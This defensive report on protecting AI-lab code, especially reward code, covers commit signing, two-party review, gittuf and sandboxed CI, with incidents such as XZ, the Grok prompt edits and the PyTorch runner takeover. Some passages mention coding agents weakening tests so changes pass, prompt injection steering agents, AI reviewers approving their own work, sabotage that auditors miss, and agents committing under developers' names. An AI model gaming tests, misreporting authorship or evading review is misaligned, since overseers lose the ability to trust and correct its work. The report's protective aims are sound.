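Sharma and colleagues measured how common signing is in 60 popular open-source repositories, 15 each from machine learning, databases, security and web development. They collected every commit on the main branches from 28 April 2020 to the end of 2024, starting a year before GitHub introduced vigilant mode. GitHub had verified 33% of the 869,437 commits.

That figure includes many commits that GitHub or a bot had signed automatically. The researchers excluded all commits made through GitHub's website, then checked the most active accounts in each repository by hand and removed the bots. This left 399,520 commits by people, and GitHub had verified 9.65% of them.

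| Type of repository | Verified commits | Committers with at least one verified commit |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28.35% | 18.48% |
| Web development | 12.77% | 10.67% |
| Databases | 5.95% | 6.38% |
| Machine learning | 2.55% | 4.75% |

The machine-learning group includes PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers, which many training jobs use. Signing became more common after vigilant mode arrived, but from 2023 it declined in every group except databases. The researchers could not explain the decline. They attribute the low rate of signing to a fiddly setup, the difficulty of managing keys on several computers, and how few projects require signatures.

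The study probably undercounts careful developers a little. If someone signs every commit but combines them on GitHub's website when merging, the result counts as a web commit and is excluded. The study also covers only public projects, and an AI laboratory may well be stricter with its private code. Still, when 97% of commits lack a verified signature, a missing one is no reason for suspicion, so a forged commit wouldn't stand out. Requiring signatures on a branch fixes this by blocking unsigned commits.

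### Stolen keys, shared keys and lost signatures

Someone who copies Alice's private key can sign as Alice, and the signatures will be valid. Keeping the key on a hardware device makes copying much harder. Keys on build servers are more exposed, because every program that runs in the build may be able to read them. The malicious code in Trivy searched build machines for key files.

A key on a build server also doesn't identify a particular person. Mockus found 2,651 keys that had each signed for more than 50 authors and classed them as shared keys belonging to organisations or build systems. About 23,000 keys had each signed for two apparently unrelated people, so sharing also happens on a smaller scale. With keyless signing, a build job can obtain a short-lived certificate in its own name. Chainguard, a security company that promotes Gitsign, notes that this removes the need to store a long-lived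 secret on the build server.

If Alice discovers that her key was stolen, she can revoke it, but the thief's earlier commits stay marked as verified. GitHub checks a signature once, when the commit arrives, and stores the result permanently. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) explains that the company introduced this in 2024 so that old commits would stay verified after people changed keys or left. This is reasonable for honest commits, which are the vast majority, but after a theft somebody has to find the thief's commits by hand. GitHub records when it verified each commit, so the team can list everything signed with Alice's key since the earliest possible date of the theft and ask her which commits are hers.

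Merging can remove a signature. "Squashing" combines all the commits in a proposal into one, and "rebasing" copies them onto the end of the main branch. Both create new commits with new hashes, so the old signatures aren't valid for them. If Alice's team squashes on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the result with its own key. If the team uses the website's "rebase and merge" option, the new commits are unsigned. GitHub suggests that developers rebase on their own machines instead, where they can sign the new commits. A team that squashes should keep the original proposal, because it may hold the only copy of Alice's signature.

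### Commits made by AI agents

Coding agents usually commit by running `git commit` on the developer's computer, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Git then fills in the developer's name and, if automatic signing is on and the key is unlocked, signs with the developer's key. A commit signed this way has a valid signature from a developer who may never have read it.

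Agents that commit with a developer's Git credentials have already made some records badly misleading. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models wrote all the formal code. Of its 2,778 commits, 1,990 name a person as the author and don't mention an agent, because agents in the early sessions used whatever Git credentials were on the developers' machines.

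Many agents identify themselves with a "co-author trailer", a line such as `Co-authored-by: Claude` at the end of the commit message. The trailer is free text, like the author's name, and anyone can add or delete it. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four products and found no common practice. Claude Code adds a trailer to commits unless the user turns it off. Copilot's cloud agent lists itself as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author. Devin commits under a bot's name, and Cursor signs its agent's commits as coming from Cursor.

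Even within one small company, the trailers can be unreliable. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of his own start-up, where agents worked through employees' GitHub accounts. He took 342 merged proposals from his account that had no agent marker, compared them with saved transcripts, and found that agents had opened at least 330 of them. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) also points out that a squash merge can drop the trailers along with the original commits.

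Agent commits are hard to identify accurately afterwards. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the markers from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained programs to recognise the agents' work. The best clues were long messages and large changes. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. But agents had made only about 6% of the commits, and two-thirds of the commits the best program flagged were labelled as human. Some of those were probably agent commits that never had a marker, so the true accuracy may be somewhat better. That accuracy is still far too low to settle who wrote the reward line, and the researchers advise recording the agent when it commits.

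The best way to do that is to give each agent its own account and key. This has become easier since 2025, when Copilot's cloud agent could not sign commits and the developer at safnet had to switch off the signature requirement before accepting its work. The agent has signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), and each commit message links to a log of the session that produced it. A reviewer who finds a plus sign in the reward line can then see which agent made the change, who gave it the task and what it did.

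A separate account for the agent does not protect Alice's own key if the agent runs on her computer. She also has to keep that key where the agent can't use it, for example on a hardware device that she must touch for each signature.

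## Approval and review by a second maintainer

A signature can show that Alice changed the reward line, but not that the change was a good idea. Alice may have made a mistake, or she may be the attacker. The usual remedy is to require a second person to approve the change before the merge. A mistake is then merged only if both people miss it, and a saboteur needs an accomplice, a second stolen account or a colleague who isn't paying attention.

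### The four source levels of SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a set of security requirements that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, maintains. Version 1.2 has four levels for the way an organisation manages its source code, and separate levels for build systems. SLSA's *Source* defines the source levels roughly like this:

| Level | What the organisation must do | What that means for the reward line |
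|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system such as Git | Every version of the line has an identifier |
| 2 | Preserve the full history and issue a tamper-resistant record for each new version | Investigators can find out when the plus sign arrived and who put it there |
| 3 | Enforce its own rules on protected branches, without gaps | If the laboratory says it tests every change, the platform blocks untested ones |
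| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | Alice can't merge the plus sign alone |

Level 3 requires an organisation to enforce the rules it has chosen, but those rules don't have to include review, so one employee may still be able to change the reward code alone. Level 4 requires two-party review, which SLSA (2025) called "a controversial topic" in its community, which had already put the matter off once. One difficulty is that many open-source projects have a single maintainer, with no one else to ask for a review.

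### What counts as two-party review

At SLSA level 4, either one trusted person uploads the change and another reviews it, or two trusted people review it. SLSA also sets conditions that each block a way of getting around this rule.

The approval has to cover the final version of the change. If a second maintainer approves a harmless tidy-up and the author then adds even one character, somebody must review the proposal again.

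An approval also applies only in one context, such as one branch of one repository. The laboratory might deliberately train a harmful chatbot on an experimental branch to check whether its safety tests detect the harm. The plus sign is correct there, and Bob would be right to approve it. His approval must not carry over when someone copies that commit to the branch that trains the real product.

Reviewers also need to see, in readable form, what will happen if they accept a change. For text, a diff is enough. For images, compiled programs and other files that people can't read directly, SLSA only recommends that the platform offer some help, so a reviewer who sees "binary file changed" may approve the change without knowing what it does.

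None of this sets a standard for how carefully reviewers read the code. SLSA recommends that a review cover at least the code's security-relevant properties, but the platform would accept an approval given after two seconds.

### AI agents as authors and reviewers

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI agent can't be either of the two trusted people a change needs. If an agent proposes a change from its own account, two people have to review it. If the agent works through Alice's account, Alice counts as the uploader and only Bob has to review the change, even though Alice may not have read any of the code. This is another reason to give agents their own accounts.

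GitHub's rule for its own coding agent falls between those cases. According to *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, a person who assigns a task to the agent can't approve the result on a branch that requires approvals. Alice therefore can't have the agent write her idea and then approve it herself. But if the branch requires only one approval, only one human has to look at the code.

SLSA allows an organisation to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a rule, for instance by letting it merge without review. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation authorises for defined purposes and whose identity and code no single person can influence. SLSA's examples are Dependabot and programs that move code between repositories.

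A coding agent fits that definition badly. Its behaviour depends on what it reads as well as on its own code, so a single outsider may be able to influence it through prompt injection. The exception also covers only robots that contribute changes, so it does not allow a robot to act as a reviewer.

Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count an approval from Copilot, its AI reviewer, towards the number a branch requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's. If the setting is on and a branch requires only one approval, Copilot could write a change and approve it. The only human involved might be the person who requested the change, which wouldn't meet level 4. Counting Copilot's approval seems acceptable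 for documentation, but a laboratory should exclude its reward code, data filters, evaluation code and the files that configure the checks.

Old exemptions are also worth checking. In November 2025, when the coding agent could not yet sign commits, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) described how administrators could exempt it from selected sets of rules. If one of those sets includes the approval rule, the agent is exempt from that too. The agent now signs its commits, so there is little reason to keep the exemption.

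### Whose approval counts, and for how long

Any second engineer can approve a change under the basic rule, including one who has never seen the reward code. GitHub lets a team name "code owners" for particular files in a file called `CODEOWNERS`. In the invented laboratory it might look like this:

```
*            @lab/engineers
/reward/     @lab/safety
/.github/    @lab/security
```

If several lines match a file, the last one applies. Adding `*.py @lab/engineers` at the bottom would give the engineers control of every Python file in the reward folder, although the new line doesn't mention that folder. GitHub also skips lines with invalid syntax and ignores teams that lack write access to the repository, so a typo can remove a protection without anyone noticing.

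GitHub reads the code owners from the branch that a pull request would merge into, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewer. Guix checks the list of keys in the parent commit for the same reason. An attacker could still remove the reward folder's entry from `CODEOWNERS` in one pull request and change the reward in the next. GitHub's *About code owners* advises assigning an owner to the `CODEOWNERS` file itself, as the last line above does.

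Approval from one code owner is enough, even when a line in the CODEOWNERS file lists several. A laboratory that wants two members of its safety team to approve a change needs a different rule, which GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes. That rule can require up to ten approvals from a specific team for changes to specific files. If the number is set to zero, GitHub notifies the team but doesn't wait for its answer.

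An approval can also outlive the code that earned it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. Two settings address this, and they block different tricks:

| Setting | Bob approves, then Alice adds the plus sign | Bob adds the plus sign to Alice's proposal, then approves it |
|---|---|---|
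| Neither | Can merge | Can merge |
| New commits cancel earlier approvals | Blocked until someone approves again | Can merge |
| Someone other than the last person to push must approve | Blocked until someone other than Alice approves the new version | Blocked until someone other than Bob approves |

In the right-hand column, only Bob has agreed to the plus sign, but his approval looks like a second opinion because the proposal carries Alice's name. The same trick works on a proposal from an AI agent. A laboratory should turn on both settings, because older approvals still count towards the total if only the last setting is on.

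A reviewer who spots the plus sign can block the merge by requesting changes, but by default anyone with write access to the repository can dismiss that review. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) introduced a way to limit dismissal to named people, teams or apps. For reward code, that list should be short.

### Approvals that don't depend on the platform

A second maintainer's approval on GitHub is stored in GitHub's database. As *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) points out, Git has no built-in support for required reviews, so copying a repository doesn't copy its review rules or approvals. Anyone checking whether the maintainer approved a change has to trust GitHub. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) describes how a malicious platform could abuse that trust by telling each developer that someone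 else had approved the change, so that none of them would see a false claim about themselves.

Their alternative, gittuf, keeps signed approvals inside the repository. Its rules have the form "m of n": at least m people from a list of n must sign. If the laboratory's rule for the main branch is two of Alice, Bob and Carol, a change goes through these steps:

1. Alice proposes the change. Bob signs an approval that contains the name of the branch, the commit it points to now and the hash of the top folder as it will be after the merge.
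2. Alice updates the branch and signs an entry in a log that records every movement of a branch or tag. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, as Git commits do.
3. Anyone who downloads the repository checks that two different people on the list have signed, and that the folder hash in the approval matches the code.

The branch name ties Bob's approval to one context, and the folder hash ties it to the final version, so the signature itself enforces two of SLSA's conditions. The signature also covers the current commit, to stop someone from using an old approval to move the branch back to an earlier state. Bob signs the folder's hash instead of the new commit's hash because the commit will include its creation time, which nobody knows in advance.

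Changes to the rules can also require several signatures, so that no administrator can lower the approval threshold alone. In tests on the Git and Kubernetes repositories, gittuf increased storage by less than 4% and the average time to check an update by at most 0.59 seconds.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues also examined seven past attacks on source code and concluded that gittuf would have protected against all of them. One was a 2018 attack on Gentoo, a Linux project, in which an intruder took over an administrator's account, removed the real developers and uploaded code meant to delete users' files. GitHub's branch rules did not stop the intruder because the stolen account could change them.

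A platform under an attacker's control can still accept a bad commit, but people and machines that run gittuf's check can detect it and restore the previous version. A training cluster that skips the check gets no benefit, and full protection requires every developer to use gittuf, which few do so far. Bloomberg was piloting gittuf in early 2025, and OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) reports that the foundation decided that June to promote it from experimental status.

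The signing rules in gittuf derive from The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering software updates safely. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), which introduced TUF, assumes that attackers will steal some keys. An update needs signatures from t of n keys, so a thief with t − 1 of them can't get anything installed. The paper also assumes that the project handles its own source code securely, which is the earlier stage that gittuf covers.

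| | Platform approval | gittuf | TUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people approve | A proposed change | An update to a branch | A published release |
| Where the approval is | In the platform's database | In the repository | In signed files published with the software |
| Who can check it | The platform | Anyone with a copy of the repository | Any computer that installs the software |
| Who can change the rules | Any one administrator | A set number of the repository's owners | A set number of holders of the root keys |

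LiteLLM's attackers needed only one set of stolen credentials to publish their malicious packages. If publishing had required two signatures, with the keys on separate machines, they would have had to steal a second key.

### How much a second approval helps

If each of ten maintainers has a 2% chance per year of an attacker gaining control of their account and key, and we assume for now that these events are independent, the chance that all ten stay safe for a year is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore 18.3%. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 16.7%, which leaves a 1.6% chance that at least two are. Requiring two people for a merge instead of one thus reduces the attacker's chance from 18.3% to 1.6%, a factor of about eleven.

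The number of people on the list matters as much as the number of approvals:

| People who can approve | At least one falls | At least two fall | At least three fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.23% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.6% | 0.09% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 26.4% | 7.8% |

By this measure, a laboratory where any two of 50 engineers can together change the reward code is worse off than one where any one of ten can change it alone. Approver lists also tend to grow, because people change teams and nobody removes them. TUF's *Security* recommends that trust expire unless somebody renews it, which is a sensible rule for approvers too.

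The 2% is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real figure. Samuel and colleagues concede that the probability of a key being compromised is difficult to determine. The assumption that keys are compromised independently is a bigger problem. It is reasonable if the threat is a thief who steals laptops one at a time, but poor if the threat is a flaw in the company's login service, a malicious package that every developer installs, or a coding agent with access to everybody's keys.

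Adding a 1% chance of an event that compromises all ten maintainers at once raises the chance that at least two are compromised from 1.6% to 2.6%. The chance that at least three are compromised rises from 0.09% to about 1.1%, so a third approval helps far less than the table suggests. The 1.6% is best read as what a laboratory could achieve if no single event could compromise several maintainers. Hardware keys and reviewers from different teams bring the actual risk closer to that figure.

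The calculation also assumes that an honest reviewer always stops a bad change. If honest reviewers miss half of them, an attacker who controls exactly one account succeeds half the time, and the total risk is 16.7% × 0.5 + 1.6%, or about 10%. Most of the benefit of the second approval is then lost, and the attacker can try again with a different change.

### Grok's system prompt, 2025

In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out. Babuschkin argued that the system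 was working as it should because xAI let users see the prompt. That description is generous, since the public was the first to review the change.

Three months later, on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody again changed the prompt of the Grok account on X, and the chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".

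That last promise suggests that until then, at least one employee could change the system prompt without review. The company did not say who made the change or how they avoided the review, so outsiders can't tell whether someone misused an administrator's powers to bypass a review that the platform enforced, as at SLSA's level 3 or 4, or whether the review was only a matter of policy. A system prompt needs the same branch protection as the reward code, even if it is only a few paragraphs of plain English.

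### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Social media posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said the incident had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

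In November 2024, ByteDance sued a former intern in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. The company alleges that the intern, unhappy with how the team allocated computing resources, wrote and altered code to disrupt colleagues' training jobs in June and July. Coverage of the suit reports these claims but no judgment.

If they are true, the case shows that two-party review protects only code that has to pass through it. Researchers try out many small changes a day, often from personal branches or shared folders, and asking a colleague to approve each one would stop the work. A laboratory can reasonably leave such experiments unreviewed if nobody can alter a colleague's job and no model from an unreviewed job can go into a product.

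### XZ, where the attacker became a maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in most Linux systems. For years it had one principal maintainer, Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. During 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes directly.

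In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular private key run commands on other people's servers. Some of the malicious code was in binary files disguised as test data, and some was in the release archives but not in the Git repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor at the end of March after noticing that logins to his test machine took about half a second longer than they should. By then the bad versions had mainly reached the testing editions of several Linux distributions, and the attacker had spent more than two years on the project.

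Nobody had stolen an account or a key. The attacker, Jia Tan, had become one of the n maintainers. A rule of two approvals would have required Collin to agree to each change, but he would have been reviewing test files that no human can read, from a colleague who had been helpful for two years. The arithmetic above doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that maintainers are compromised at random. Jia Tan chose a project with one tired maintainer and volunteered to help maintain it. AI laboratories depend on many packages in the same position.

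### What human reviewers catch

Experiments on security review have had discouraging results. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, and on average they found a little over two. More experienced developers did not reliably do better.

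In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them professionals, to review code that failed to check user input, a common flaw that is not hard to fix. Sixty participants couldn't find it even after the researchers warned them it was there.

In a later experiment, *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked 150 participants to review code that contained a vulnerability. Telling some of them to pay attention to security made those reviewers about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers tailored it to the change.

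The participants in these studies were reading unfamiliar code, so a team that works on its reward function every week should catch more flaws. On the other hand, the flaws were ordinary mistakes that nobody was trying to hide. A laboratory could easily show reviewers a specific question, such as "Does this change which answers earn a higher reward?", whenever a proposal touches the reward folder. Reviewers would then probably check details such as a plus sign more carefully.

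### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they already review a lot of code. But it is hard to say how many problems they catch, because most studies don't measure that. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools in 178 GitHub repositories. How often developers acted on the comments varied widely between tools. They acted more often on short comments that included code, and on comments from reviews that a person had requested. However, developers can act on unimportant comments and ignore correct ones.

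Anthropic's finding that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of its past bugs is more relevant. This is an improvement because every other check had missed those bugs.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect. In a 2026 test on machine-learning research code, the best AI auditor reached an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a randomly chosen sabotaged project and a randomly chosen honest one, it rated the honest one as more suspicious about a quarter of the time. Its top-ranked fix was right 42% of the time. Stronger models released since may well do better, but a laboratory would need evidence of this before letting one replace a human approver.

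A busy colleague may also take an AI review with no comments to mean that a change is safe to merge, when it means only that the program found nothing worth raising. Copilot makes no comment in 29% of its reviews and averages about 5.1 comments per review, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. GitHub presents the silence as a virtue, and it does spare people many pointless remarks.

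In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) use the term "closed-loop AI review" for changes that one AI agent writes and another reviews. They collected only the AI reviews, so their data can't show how often humans were absent. The independence problem is worse when no human is involved. If the same model writes and reviews the reward line, it may accept a plus sign for the same reason it wrote one. A model from a different company is a better second reviewer, though it may have learned from much of the same code.

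### What review costs

At a well-run company, reviewing human-written code takes a tolerable amount of time. *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 study of Google by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, found that developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing and that the median change completed review in under four hours.

The volume of AI-written code upsets that balance. If review time grows in proportion to the amount of code, Google's 3.2 hours a week become about 26 when each engineer produces eight times as much, and a full 40-hour week at twelve and a half times. Well before that point, people are likely to read only part of the code or approve much of it without reading it.

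A second approval probably loses much of its benefit if the reviewer doesn't read the change. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three large open-source projects. They estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two additional defects after release, and those with low review participation had up to five. This is a correlation, and neglected components may have had other problems, but it fits the idea that reviews need active participation.

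AI reviewers can relieve some of the pressure on human reviewers, although they don't always save time. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2025) followed a company that introduced one. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, but the average time to close a proposal rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Today's tools are better, and some of the extra time may have gone into fixing real problems.

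Teams should give some changes more human review than others. Documentation, internal tools and throwaway scripts can go through with an AI review and at most one human approval. Reward code, data filters, evaluation code, system prompts and the files that configure the checks make up a small fraction of what a laboratory writes, so two people can still read all of it if the changes arrive in small pieces. A reviewer will probably notice a wrong plus sign in a one-line change, but could easily miss it in an agent's 2,000-line tidy-up. If a tidy-up includes a reward edit, the team should send it back and ask for that edit on its own.

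## Running a proposed change in an isolated environment

A build system often runs a proposed change before anyone has approved it, because reviewers want to see the test results first. Those tests execute the new code, so opening a pull request can be enough to run a program on somebody else's machine. That machine may hold credentials for publishing packages, have access to an internal network, and contain expensive graphics processors (GPUs). Code from the change can also run before the first test, when the build system installs a dependency or loads a settings file.

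### The PyTorch build machines

In August 2023, security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski told Meta that an outsider could take over machines that tested PyTorch. The details became public in January 2024. The machines were self-hosted runners, which the project supplied itself instead of using GitHub's. By default, such a runner goes straight from one job to the next, so a program left behind by one job can interfere with later ones.

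PyTorch required maintainers to approve test runs only for first-time contributors. Researchers therefore submitted a typo fix first, and their later proposals ran without approval (Willison, 2024). SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that they gained lasting access to a runner and extracted cloud keys and GitHub tokens, which together gave access to more than 93 repositories. An attacker with those credentials could have published a malicious PyTorch release.

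The recommended remedies were to approve every outsider's test runs and to use each runner only once. PyTorch has only partly adopted single-use runners. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as of version 2.6, some runners still handle unrelated proposals one after another, so the project avoids GitHub's store for secrets. It builds releases only on single-use machines, without cached files, and publishing them takes an extra manual step. That seems a reasonable compromise, because someone who hijacks a test runner can still spoil test results but should not be able to reach a release.

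### Setting up a safe run

The invented laboratory should start each run on a new virtual machine and destroy it afterwards. GitHub offers "just-in-time" runners that accept at most one job, but its *Secure use reference* warns that reusing the underlying hardware can still expose information. The laboratory therefore also has to clean the physical machine between jobs.

The machine should hold no credentials. For proposals from forks, GitHub's usual trigger for tests, `pull_request`, gives the job a read-only token and no other secrets. Another trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the job the repository's secrets. It is meant for chores such as labelling proposals, and is safe as long as the job runs only code from the project's own main branch. Developers sometimes use it to run the proposed code as well, a mistake known as a "pwn request". In May 2026, attackers exploited a job with this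 flaw at TanStack, which publishes JavaScript libraries. They released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

GitHub (2026) has since changed its standard action for fetching code so that it refuses by default to fetch a fork's proposal into such a job. Teams that had pinned the action to a commit hash have to update it themselves to get this protection, and a job can still fetch the same code with a plain `git fetch`. GitHub scheduled a broader default block on `pull_request_target` for 2 December 2026, but GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that it covers only public repositories. The block therefore won't apply to most of an AI laboratory's code, which is kept in private repositories.

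Jobs that need credentials should run outside the test environment. After attackers took the publishing credentials from LiteLLM's build environment, the project moved its scans and unit tests into isolated environments and its releases into a separate repository (Dholakia, *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*).

Most tests can run without network access if the laboratory supplies the pinned packages in advance. If a test needs the network, the laboratory should allow only named destinations and block the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which programs on a rented machine can often get credentials. GitHub's hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound traffic when GitHub (2026) published its security roadmap in March. The company plans to put a firewall outside the virtual machine, where it would keep working even if an attacker took full control of the machine.

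Code, data and packages should all be read-only during the run, and so should shared caches, which are easy to forget. Builds save compiled files in a cache so later builds can reuse them, and an untrusted run that can write to the cache can plant a file for a trusted build to load. The TanStack attackers poisoned a cache as part of their attack. GitHub now makes the main branch's cache read-only for `pull_request_target` jobs unless a team overrides the setting.

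Each run also needs limits on time, memory, disk space and processors. These limits stop accidental infinite loops and people who want free computing. PyTorch's policy describes specialised hardware such as GPUs as "a lucrative target for resource misuse".

The sandbox should return results in as simple a form as possible. For the reward code, it could return 1,000 rewards for 1,000 sample answers, and a program outside could check that it received exactly 1,000 numbers and compare them with the expected ones. If the sandbox returned only "pass" or "fail", the proposed code could tamper with the test program running beside it and report a pass. Keeping the expected numbers outside prevents the code from copying them. GitHub applies a similar idea to AI agents inside build jobs. According to its *Under the hood* (2026), the agents get no secrets, and the system holds back and checks everything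 they try to write.

The tests should come from the protected branch, because a developer or coding agent who can't get a test to pass may weaken it. With GitHub's `pull_request` trigger, the file that defines the job comes from the proposal, so a proposal can delete the reward test and still pass. Under a change announced in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), `pull_request_target` always takes that file from the default branch, but the job also has access to secrets. The laboratory needs the trusted file without the secrets. Even then, if the trusted file runs `make test`, the commands come from the `Makefile`, which the proposal may have edited. When someone has a good reason to change a test, the build system can run the old and new versions, and a second person can review the difference.

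### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

All these rules depend on the sandbox containing the code. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they protect the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs access these by making system calls to the kernel.

| Sandbox | What separates the code from the host | Main cost | What a flaw could expose |
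|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own kernel limits what the program can see and use | Very little | A kernel flaw can give the program control of the host |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles the system calls | Slower system calls, and some software doesn't work | A flaw in gVisor leaves roughly the protection of a container |
| Firecracker microVM | A separate kernel on minimal virtual hardware | Special software to manage the machines | An attacker needs a flaw in the virtualisation layer or the processor |
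| Ordinary virtual machine | A separate kernel on fuller virtual hardware | Slower starts and more memory | As for Firecracker, but with more virtual hardware to attack |

Tuist, a company that runs build machines, estimates that an ordinary virtual machine takes about 30 seconds to start and uses hundreds of megabytes of extra memory. Firecracker can resume a virtual machine from a saved snapshot in about 5 to 10 milliseconds, but Tuist chose Kata Containers because managing Firecracker directly would have taken months of work. Kata Containers puts each group of containers in its own small virtual machine and works with Kubernetes, the scheduler Tuist already used.

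A 30-second start hardly matters for a reward test that takes several minutes, so the laboratory has little reason to accept weaker isolation for a faster start. If coding agents start thousands of short tests an hour, microVMs make more sense. A plain container is fine for code that two people have already approved, but it is a poor barrier around code from a stranger.

### GPUs and jobs on several machines

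A program reaches a GPU through a driver, and with containers and gVisor, part of that driver runs in the host's kernel. gVisor passes permitted GPU requests to the host's NVIDIA driver, so a malicious program may be able to exploit a flaw there. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* states that gVisor doesn't protect against every NVIDIA driver flaw, though it does protect against flaws in the rest of the Linux kernel. gVisor's design document, *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly excludes any isolation between GPU jobs beyond what the driver and hardware provide.

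gVisor also supports only selected GPUs and drivers (*GPU Support*), because NVIDIA can change the driver's interface from one release to the next and gVisor has to handle each version. The laboratory may therefore be unable to test with the driver it uses for training.

A virtual machine offers better separation if it has a whole GPU to itself, because the driver can then run in the virtual machine's own kernel. But Google Cloud's microVM sandboxes don't support GPUs, and Northflank, a hosting company, uses hardware virtualisation for GPU sandboxes where it can and gVisor elsewhere. Google also advises against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxes, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. So the safest arrangement dedicates an expensive GPU to each test, even if the test needs only a tenth of it.

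Training jobs that span several machines are even harder to isolate, because the machines must exchange data. PyTorch's distributed training software has no authorisation check and sends messages unencrypted, to keep it fast. It accepts connections from anywhere and executes the work it receives, so the laboratory has to put the test machines on a private network with nothing else on it. Some high-speed features may also fail inside gVisor. Google Cloud gives the example of RDMA, which lets one machine read another's memory directly.

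Few tests need all this. The reward line, for example, is arithmetic on two numbers and runs on an ordinary processor. The laboratory can test every proposal on cheap virtual machines without GPUs and use a single GPU for tests with a small model. It can save multi-machine tests, which have the weakest isolation, for changes that two people have read and approved.

### Recording what the code does

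A recorder can also log the files the code opens, the programs it starts and the network requests it makes. It should run outside the sandbox so that the code can't edit the log. GitHub's planned firewall would link each network request to the job, step and command that made it, which should greatly reduce guesswork for investigators.

A list of actions means little by itself, because a normal test may open thousands of files. It becomes much more useful when the build system runs the current code under the same conditions and compares the two lists. Suppose a proposal at the laboratory updates a package that formats log messages:

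| Action during the test | Current code | Proposed code |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the sample answers | Yes | Yes |
| Writes a temporary file | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to open a private SSH key | No | Yes |
| Looks up the address of an unfamiliar server | No | Yes |

The sandbox contains no real key and blocks the connection, but it still records the program's attempts to find a key and to connect. A package for formatting messages has no reason to do either. The laboratory could also plant a fake key, in case the program stops when it doesn't find one.

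Some differences are harmless, such as the random names of temporary files or the order in which parallel programs do things. Running the current code several times shows which actions vary even without the change, so the comparison can ignore them.

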